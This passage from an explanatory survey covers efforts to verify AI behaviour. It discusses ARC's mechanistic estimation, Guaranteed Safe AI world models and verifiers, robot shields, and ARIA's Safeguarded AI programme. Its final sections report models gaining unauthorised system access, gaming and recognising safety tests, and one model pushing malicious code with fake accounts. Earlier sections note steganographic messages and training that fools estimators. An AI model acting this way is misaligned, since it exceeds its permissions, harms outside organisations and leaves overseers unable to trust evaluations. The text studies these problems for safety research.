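- for every C with the property P(C), there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1;
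- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

It would be an outrageous coincidence for P(C) to hold for a random circuit. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and each has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that does too, so the expected number of such cases is about 2ⁿ. The probability of none is about e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 10 is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the final zeros into ones, and this reason is short enough to fit in π.

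If the second condition covered 100% of the circuits without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists reject. The actual conjecture is much weaker because V may wrongly accept some circuits. For example, some circuits leave the first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n with no visible pattern. Each is expected to have about one violation of P(C), so roughly 37% have none. V has to accept that 37%, and the only structure π can describe is the untouched bits. The other 63% have the same structure, so V will probably accept them too, which a proof checker could never do.

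ARC believes the conjecture because of Gowers's principle, but its researchers doubt that anyone could prove it. They suspect that it is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have the property by luck. The conjecture could also be true for an uninteresting reason. ARC dropped an early version partly because a V that only ran the circuit on a few inputs could have satisfied it.

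Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) write in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that if the conjecture is true and someone finds an accurate V, that would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. They add that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and AI models probably contain some.

A proposed version for neural networks needs random networks that behave like random functions. Ordinary ReLU networks don't, because the average of ReLU(z) for standard normal z is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 rather than zero, which makes the outputs for different inputs more alike with every layer. Subtracting this average from each unit makes the outputs nearly independent. The coincidence to explain would then be that no input in a certain set makes all the outputs negative. However, near-independence requires extremely wide networks,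 and for most activation functions the required width grows exponentially with depth.

### Random networks and the estimation contest

The clearest success so far is the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026), which estimates the average output of ReLU networks with random weights on normally distributed inputs. For networks of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of ε. An improved form of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough, so it is faster for sufficiently wide networks.

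For networks of a realistic size, with 4 hidden layers of 256 units, the best algorithms also beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same squared error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. They did even better on rare events. With N samples, a tester learns almost nothing about events much rarer than one in N, but with similar computation ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller to within 30%. Its actual running time was often longer than sampling's because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise it for hardware.

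The advantage shrinks in deeper networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invited the public to improve on these algorithms in a contest run with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants wrote programs that read the weights of a random network and estimated the average value of each unit in its last layer. They could use any method, including sampling. According to AIcrowd's contest page, the best possible algorithms were expected to avoid sampling entirely.

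Phase 1 used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, with enough compute to run each network about 65,000 times. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, explains why cumulant propagation did badly. In these networks, an error in the estimated mean stays the same size from layer to layer, so the errors from all 32 layers accumulate. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold with 4 layers to 1.3-fold with 32. A fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

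The successful entrants still inferred the average from examples, but they used structure to make sampling more efficient. Several used a fixed set of 66,048 input directions spread very evenly through 256-dimensional space. One team's measurements imply that ordinary random inputs would give about 2.9 times as much squared error. Entrants also read the weights to find units that are almost always off, which they skipped, and units that are almost always on, which they could treat as linear. One team ran a form of cumulant propagation through the first nine layers and used it to correct the sampled result, which cut the final error by 17.6%.

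jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, updated the survey when the phase closed. By then the same team had also built a better purely mechanistic method, which reduced the squared error of third-order propagation by 77% in the last layer. It was still 7.94 times worse than quasi-Monte Carlo. The survey leaves out many strong entries, because most high-scoring entrants published nothing. Two entries at the very top had errors too small for any published technique to explain, and they disappeared from the leaderboard in the final rescoring.

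For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to be 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. The organisers were due to announce the winners in mid-November, after running the entries on new networks. No final ranking for either phase appears to be public, so it is unclear whether structural methods overtook sampling on the wider networks.

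The Phase 1 results don't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that a good estimator exists. ARC had already listed random networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width as an open problem. But no published entry found an estimator that could compete at 32 layers, even though the entrants had a strong incentive to find one and the rules encouraged them to use language models.

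### AlgZoo and trained networks

Training makes the problem much harder. In a random network, the values in each layer roughly follow a bell curve, so a few low-order cumulants describe them well. Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, and the estimator then needs a way to identify which ones to track. ARC hopes to supply this information as advice that a program updates at every training step. In May 2026, its methods still relied on random weights.

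*AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows how much work remains. It presents a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, including a family of recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. ARC defines explaining such a network as producing a mechanistic estimate of how often it is right.

The simplest network ARC describes in this family has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second largest is the smaller one. A perfect network for this task has two units. After reading x₀, they hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), whose difference is x₀. After reading x₁, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), whose difference is x₁ − x₀. That difference is positive exactly when x₀ is the smaller number.

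The trained network is almost the same. It decides by the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in different regions of the plane. In the regions where errors can occur, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong only in thin wedges beside the line x₀ = x₁, which contain about 1 in 2π × 2,048 cases, or 1 in 13,000. The measured error rate is very close to this estimate. Computing the estimate takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for similar precision.

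ARC also applies a stricter test, called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, how surprising each fact in the explanation is, plus the remaining surprise about the network's accuracy. An explanation is complete if this total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing the weights. For this network, checking the signs and sizes of the weights takes 14 bits, comparing coefficients in four regions takes 4, and the two near-equalities take 22. These add up to 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible amount of optimisation for this network.

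The next network ARC studied has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Even for a network this small, an explanation that checked every region of the input space would be too long, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to combine cases. Their estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling, and they believe they more or less understand the network.

The researchers do not understand a network with 432 parameters, which takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. They have identified what several of its 16 units do. One unit holds the largest number before the latest, another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum, and others hold the maximum with one number left out. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the remaining 11 units in the trained network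 have too many connections to interpret in this way, and the approximations introduce errors that nobody has accounted for. This partial understanding has not produced an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and would consider success a major breakthrough. The language models that people use have billions of parameters.

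### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, argues in *Returning to ARC* that the plan rests mainly on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. Mathematicians and physicists are often surprised by simulations and numerical experiments, but in nearly every case they eventually understand the result well enough to calculate it approximately. On this view, a language model differs from a table of colliding billiard balls only in being far more complicated.

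The other bet is that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than producing it by training. Christiano gives this less than even odds. The argument for it is that mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of patterns and reliably explained them. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, finds much more complex behaviour, so perhaps a similar search could find the explanations. ARC has a formal version, in which an explaining algorithm has access to the training process and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If the two take equally long, the total time doubles.

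The history of mathematics supports the second bet less strongly than the first. Mathematicians tend to choose problems on which they can make progress. In some known cases, explaining is also much harder than building. Dunbar and Aaronson note that cryptographic methods can disguise the workings of an AI model in the worst case. The person who disguised it has an explanation, but someone with only the weights may have no feasible way to find one. Watching the training from the start might avoid this problem, provided the training doesn't create similar disguises by itself.

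Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The goals are to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, including those trained on real-world data, and to produce estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling cannot. Allowing for the chance of failure, Christiano expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is wrong, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

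### False explanations

Even a successful estimator would lack the soundness of a proof checker. A mistaken explanation can make a mechanistic estimate too high or too low, while in a compact proof it can only weaken the bound, not make it false. The matching sampling principle does not require the estimator to check the explanation π, so a supplier who wanted to pass off a dangerous network as safe could send one that leaves out a crucial correlation.

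ARC accepts this because it intends a different use, in which the developer who trains the network also runs the explaining algorithm. No hostile supplier would be involved, and the accuracy guarantee would hold on average over the randomness of training. Some true explanations may also be impossible to check quickly. For example, a training program might try a huge number of random networks and keep the one with the most unusual average output. The explaining algorithm can record this selection, but it cannot produce a short argument that would convince someone who had not watched the training.

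A version with checkable explanations would have to multiply the estimator's time by the length of θ. For a network with a billion parameters, that means at least a billion times as long, which the Alignment Research Center doesn't expect to be feasible in practice.

Even without a hostile supplier, training can also produce a network that misleads the estimator. Winer describes a plan to train a model until the estimate of its catastrophic behaviour is acceptably small. Such training rewards any change that lowers the estimate, whether the change makes the model safer or makes the estimate wrong. An estimator that is accurate for typical networks could be badly wrong about a network trained to have a low estimate. The plan therefore needs an estimator that stays accurate throughout this training, which is a much stronger requirement than matching the average error of sampling.

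## Guarantees about outputs and surrounding systems

Compact proofs, extracted programs and mechanistic estimates all require some analysis of the network. Engineers can also leave the network opaque and check its outputs before they take effect. A self-proving model works this way for questions with exact answers, such as greatest common divisors. Physical actions are harder to check because their safety depends on what happens next, so the check needs a mathematical description of the surroundings.

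### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide such a check into three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its environment.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model.
- The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

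A Guaranteed Safe AI system comes with a guarantee of this kind. The definition also requires the specification to reflect the level of risk that society accepts. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where feasible it should allow for more than can really happen. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computing time, so a system can qualify with a nonzero failure rate.

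Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give if people managed to build it.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
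| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Formal logic in which neural networks supply some concepts | Automated search for failures, using only outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
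| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. The highest grade for world models is to need none. The sorting specification from the first section meets this grade, since whether a list is in order doesn't depend on the world. Few requirements on physical machines are independent of the world in this way. One system can also mix levels, for instance with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

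### One action of a power-grid controller

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes electrical grids as a good use for the scheme because engineers understand them well. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the scheme would work.

A grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe, falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Suppose a neural network proposes cutting a gas plant's output by 30 megawatts. The specification requires the frequency to stay between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz for the next ten seconds. The world model is

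df/dt = k · (supply − demand),

where k lies between 0.0004 and 0.0006 hertz per second for each megawatt, depending on which generators are running. Supply currently equals the forecast demand, but real demand may differ from the forecast by up to 20 megawatts. The meter reads 50.00 hertz and may be wrong by 0.01.

In the worst case, demand is 20 megawatts above the forecast, so the cut leaves the grid 50 megawatts short. The frequency then falls by 0.0006 × 50 × 10 = 0.3 hertz, from 49.99 to 49.69, so the verifier rejects the action. The network next proposes a cut of 10 megawatts. The worst shortage is now 30 megawatts, so the frequency falls no lower than 49.81 hertz. If demand is instead 20 megawatts below the forecast, the frequency rises to 50.07 hertz at most. The verifier accepts this action, and the plant carries it out.

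The verifier didn't need the network's weights, but it did need a world model with ranges in it. Using only best guesses, with k = 0.0005 and demand exactly as forecast, it would have predicted a fall to 49.85 and approved the larger cut. Ammann calls a model with suitably wide ranges a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can really happen and usually more.

The network needs a new proof before the ten seconds are up, and nobody can switch off a grid if the proof doesn't arrive. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend a trustworthy backup. Here it could be a battery that can supply 60 megawatts at once. In the worst state that the verifier permits, the battery turns a shortage of 30 megawatts into a surplus of 30, and the frequency stops falling. Ammann describes a design called black-box simplex, in which the verifier only has to prove that the backup could still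 rescue the system after the next step or two, so short proofs are useful even for a system that runs for years.

A runtime monitor can also check whether the grid's behavior fits the world model. Suppose demand is 40 megawatts above the forecast, which the model rules out. After four seconds the frequency has fallen by 0.12 hertz, but the model allows a fall of at most 0.072. Meter error can't explain the difference, so the monitor turns on the battery at about 49.88 hertz and the fall stops. According to the world model, a 40-megawatt battery would have been enough, but with one that size the frequency would have kept falling. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues, in their example of a self-driving car, want the backup's own world model to make weaker assumptions.

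### Shields on a robot

A runtime shield checks each action that a system proposes and replaces any that fails the check. It can be used with a network of any size. However, checking every action takes time, and the replacement may be safe but of little use for the task.

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) reduced the shield's work by verifying part of the robot's controller in advance. They split the controller into a large model and a small network. The large model converts camera images and, in most of the tasks, a written instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small network, which has two layers of 32 units, uses that list and readings from safety sensors, such as the distances to nearby obstacles, to choose the action.

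The verifier examines only the small network. A typical rule forbids certain actions, such as driving forward, when the sensors show an obstacle close ahead. The rule must hold for every list of numbers the large model could send, so the guarantee holds even if the large model's output is completely wrong about the scene. Before deployment, the verifier identifies a certified region of the small network's inputs, where the network's actions obey the rules. The shield intervenes only outside that region.

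| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional playground | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0% | 1.13% |
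| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0% | 0.74% |

The shield replaced about one in 90 actions from SmolVLA, an existing model that turns images and instructions into robot commands, yet the success rate fell by 12 percentage points. A robot may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, so even a low replacement rate can spoil many attempts.

Corsi and colleagues also tried the method on a physical robot, for 18 runs. The robot collided in 27.8% of runs without the shield and in none with it. It reached its goal in 61.1% of runs either way. This is good evidence that the shield helps, but 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 15%.

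The certificates do not rule out violations. The verifier relies partly on sampling, and in the simulations it aimed for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region, where the shield is off, breaks the rules. If the robot visits some states a hundred times as often as it would when visiting all states equally, the proved limit on violations for the custom indoor model is 39% of steps, although the observed rate was zero.

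The rules also cover only what the safety sensors measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass placed too near the edge of a table, a hazard that a distance sensor can't detect. People still have to rely on the large model to identify hazards like this.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar division for cars, drones and robots generally. It proposes assuring the whole system rather than treating the foundation model as its trusted core. A monitor would watch the learned controller, and a simpler, verified controller would take over when necessary.

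### The case for demanding proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). However intelligent a system is, it cannot prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible, and a cheap, simple machine can check its proofs. People could therefore require proofs from an AI system they neither understand nor trust.

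Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal extends Necula's proof-carrying code from programs to physical equipment. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, manufacture it and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, the design software would release only designs that it could prove safe, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would not run without a proof. The chips running the AI would reject any program that lacked a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that neural networks would help to discover algorithms and write verified code, but that the most powerful programs in use would generally not be neural networks.

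For any one action, the argument needs four premises:

1. The world model allows for everything relevant that could really happen.
2. The specification rules out the harms that people care about.
3. A verifier can find a proof in time that the action meets the specification within the world model.
4. The real equipment behaves as the world model describes.

If all four premises are true, the action is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro add that a powerful hostile AI will probably find the vulnerabilities in any system for which no safety proof exists. This is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't make any of the premises true.

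### World models that are accurate enough

Tegmark and Omohundro write that people can precisely model "physical, digital, and social systems" as formal systems. Andrew Dickson, whose objections Ammann quotes and answers, replies that proofs about such systems concern only simplified and uncertain representations of them. Engineers who verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander proved that the program would run as designed, but not that the lander would reach the surface safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

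Dickson's objection is stronger for biology and society, where nobody has a complete set of rules. Even with the rules, a prediction would need data about starting conditions, such as the state of a patient's cells, that nobody can fully collect. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, where they note that a perfect theory of physics wouldn't by itself show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that people have to infer from observations.

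Ammann replies that a world model can be true without being exact. The grid model predicts only a range for the frequency, and the meter reading can be slightly wrong. Ammann also argues that engineers can often ignore small-scale detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most human players. But that approximation had no proved limit on its error, so the example shows that simple models can be useful, not that they can support guarantees.

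Ranges reduce the need for measurement but don't remove it. If the grid's meter is wrong by 0.05 hertz instead of 0.01, the proof about the 10-megawatt cut is still valid, but the frequency could fall to 49.77 hertz. Widening every range to be safe can also make the verifier too strict. If demand could differ from the forecast by 100 megawatts, the verifier would reject every action, including doing nothing.

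The central disagreement is therefore whether a model of an important system can allow a wide enough range of outcomes to be true, but a narrow enough range to permit useful actions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to Ammann that the claim that one can is "risible" and the agenda "vaporware". He also complained that supporters use closed, well-understood domains to argue that the scheme is feasible, but the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Another commenter thought "vaporware" was unfair because the proposals were then less than two years old and several funded projects were testing them.

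People are the hardest part of the environment to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things each person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe in every case. This works for a pedestrian who may step in any direction at up to a certain speed. For a chatbot, the list would have to include almost anything a reader might do with an answer, so hardly any answer would pass. Ammann agrees that the scheme isn't promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

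Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be right, but the AI's world model could be as unreadable as its weights. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes a related distinction between prediction and assurance. A learned model may predict more collisions in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know what happens to a particular car when visibility drops, and at what point its sensors stop being reliable. Learned world models usually leave out such causes and operating limits.

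The world model may need to be extremely accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps gives a probability of safety of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A grid controller that acts every ten seconds takes about 3.15 million steps a year. The guaranteed probability of a safe year is only about 4% if ε is one in a million, and 99.7% if ε is one in a billion. The real probability would be higher, because many errors are harmless and a monitor can catch others.

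Somebody also has to justify the value of ε. By the 3/n rule, testing for an error rate of one in a billion would take three billion steps without an error, or about 950 years on one grid. Simulations can't replace those observations, because their purpose is to check whether the simulation matches reality. Engineers can reason from physics and from the records of many grids, but the guarantee then depends on that reasoning too.

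### Specifications that capture harm

A specification that covers only frequency would let a controller balance the grid by cutting off a hospital. Engineers can add a rule about hospitals, and other rules as they think of them. Ammann argues that this is manageable because the scheme requires only a description of the states that a particular system must never enter, not a formula for everything people value.

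Even so, Dalrymple and colleagues warn that if a specification uses a measurable substitute for harm, the substitute may track harm closely in normal conditions but stop doing so once a powerful AI system searches for the best way to satisfy it. They add that other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what a system should do. A written specification at least lets outsiders look for gaps.

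In DNA synthesis, for example, how hard it is to prove safety depends on the choice of specification. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann proposes a narrower check that compares each protein of the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus in, since a virus that can't enter cells can't infect anyone. The check would reject some useful gene therapies, and it depends on predicting accurately how proteins bind.

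Omohundro says in a comment on the same post that he and Tegmark intended a biosafety board, not a program, to decide which DNA is safe. The board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. This specification is easy to write and check, but it leaves the scientific judgement to the board, which would also have to consider whether someone could join approved fragments into a dangerous sequence.

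An opaque AI system could also satisfy the specification and still hide messages in its answers. If 1,024 settings of a power plant are all acceptable, each choice among them can carry ten bits of information. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so the system can only give that answer or decline. Where that is too strict, people could limit the number of acceptable answers. One commenter noted that the system's response time could still carry a message.

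### Tractable checks and AI-written proofs

Ammann largely agrees with critics that nobody can reason formally about the weights of a large model, but argues that the scheme avoids this problem because its proofs are about the world model. Checking a single action over a few seconds is also much easier than checking everything a network might do. A few multiplications were enough for the simplified grid, but a real grid has many interacting parts, and the coNP limit on short certificates applies to proofs about complicated systems as well as networks.

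Until recently, the labour of writing proofs was the main obstacle to verifying even ordinary software. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, proved its main properties, but Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort gargantuan. In early 2025, Ammann cited AI systems' progress on the miniF2F benchmark, where the share of problems they could prove rose from 26% to 63% within a year.

AI systems have since proved much harder theorems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)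 that they certified it the next day. A version of 76,000 lines appeared five days after the release, and Rubinstein (2026) also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Proof search, for both mathematics and code, has become far easier than it was at the time of the debates quoted above.

People can trust the result without reading 17 million lines, because the statement of the theorem takes only a few lines once the standard definitions are in place and, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, a proof checker may need only a few hundred lines of code. With proof-carrying code, a company could likewise accept a program from an AI system it doesn't trust, provided someone had read the specification.

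Trust then depends on the specification, the assumptions and the checker. A proof can be valid even if the specification is incomplete, like the sorting rule that a routine returning only zeros would satisfy. Dalrymple, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), says that AI systems in training find it much harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof must cover all cases. This is true when the specification is fixed, but an AI system that also writes the specification could weaken it to make its task easier.

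Some faulty assumptions are harder to notice. If an AI-written model of the grid required k to be both above 0.0006 and below 0.0004, no possible future would satisfy the model. Every action would then pass, because a statement about all possible futures is automatically true when there are none. A checker would accept the proof, so people or other programs have to test separately that the assumptions are consistent and describe the real grid.

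Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving theorems but doubted that it would help soon enough with building models and specifications. The Riemann proof supports the first point but doesn't settle the second, because mathematicians had already stated the problem exactly. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and find counterexamples that reveal mistakes, while human experts audit the result. This could speed up the work considerably, but it can't supply measurements that nobody has made.

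### The equipment in the proof and in the building

A customer with a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser may still not know whether it applies to the machine in the laboratory. Dickson points out that the wiring might differ from the design, or someone might have installed a secret way to bypass the controls. Ammann answers that cryptographic methods can tie a proof to a particular system and show that nobody has altered the proof, but acknowledges that people also need trustworthy hardware.

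Verified software doesn't protect against faults that its model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. The proofs assumed that memory would keep what the program stored. Dalrymple and colleagues propose verifying simple components first, including sensors and processors that reveal tampering, and building larger systems from them.

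That remedy would close part of the gap, but equipment also wears out. A valve on the gas plant could stick, so that an approved cut of 10 megawatts becomes a cut of 40. This mismatch resembles the embedding gap between a network's numbers and real-world quantities, except that it can appear long after someone has checked the conversion. Inspection and runtime monitoring are therefore still needed, however good the proof is.

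### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to build the scheme is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and published the original plan in early 2024. The plan was to develop tools for writing world models and specifications, train AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the results on physical systems such as energy grids. Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

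For the machine-learning part, ARIA planned to give one organisation an £18 million grant, with applications due by 1 October 2025. It cancelled the grant in November 2025. Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so the abilities the money was meant to create would probably arrive soon without it. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

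ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of demonstrations on physical systems, although existing projects, including one that models pharmaceutical supply chains, continued to their scheduled end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the demonstrations were meant to offer a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. This plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA says events proved that assumption wrong. Ammann later replaced Dalrymple as programme director.

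In May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* set out the revised plan. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. AI is making attacks easier, which adds urgency, and it produces code faster than people can check it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

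There was also a precedent in HACMS, an earlier US military research programme, where verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. Verifying those components took a great deal of human work, which AI might now do. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly connect over the internet.

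Software also makes the premises of the argument easier to satisfy. The world model for a firewall consists mainly of the rules of a programming language and a list of what an attacker can do, with no need to model weather, cells or voters. The turn to cybersecurity is therefore sensible, but it leaves the original ambition largely untested, because a verified firewall that can keep an AI-assisted attacker out of a power station would not show that an AI system could run the station safely.

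The first call for cybersecurity projects closed on 1 July 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team building verified components, and £2 million to £3 million for a team to attack them. In September ARIA opened a rolling call for security software ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, funded teams will work in eight-week cycles, and the attacking team will test each system. ARIA was due to notify the first applicants on 30 November 2026, and the programme is scheduled to end in late 2027.

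## What a verifiable account of behaviour would buy for safety

A verified firewall can protect a power station from an AI system, but it doesn't show how that system behaves. Researchers who want proofs or estimates about the model itself hope to learn about failures too rare to test for, draw conclusions that don't depend on how the model behaves during tests, give outsiders evidence they can check, and use predictions of the model's behaviour in training. These benefits need different kinds of guarantee, hardly any of which exist yet for large language models.

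### Failures too rare to test for

Suppose a model has a fault that appears once in a billion uses. The probability that a million tests, drawn at random from real use, will include it is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1%. If people then use the model a billion times a day, the fault will appear about once a day on average. By the 3/n rule, ruling it out would take about three billion tests.

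A failure can be very rare overall but much more common in particular circumstances. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. That is one per 120 million transcripts, but all four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, where a mistake had connected the models to the open internet. An earlier search, limited to about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, had already found three of them, or one per 47,000.

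An average-case bound would be enough to protect against accidental failures, provided it was precise to about one in a billion. Attackers search for inputs that cause failures, so protection against them needs a worst-case guarantee. Verifiers have proved such guarantees for small networks like those of ACAS Xu, but nobody has proved that a chatbot is free of dangerous failures.

Mechanistic estimates could also help. The Alignment Research Center's results on random networks suggest that its algorithm could sometimes estimate the probability of events as rare as one in 100 million, using only as much computation as a million runs. The fault in the example is ten times rarer, and the method doesn't yet work on trained networks.

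### Models that recognise tests

A larger sample is of little use if the model behaves differently in tests than in use. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose within months from almost nothing to near the level of their US counterparts.

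The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently as a result, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose changed its results substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose changed them substantially in the opposite direction.

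peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a prompt to say that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative. The added line hints at the purpose of the test, so the result may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

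Developers have similar trouble interpreting their own results. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its developer. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models could tell they were being tested.

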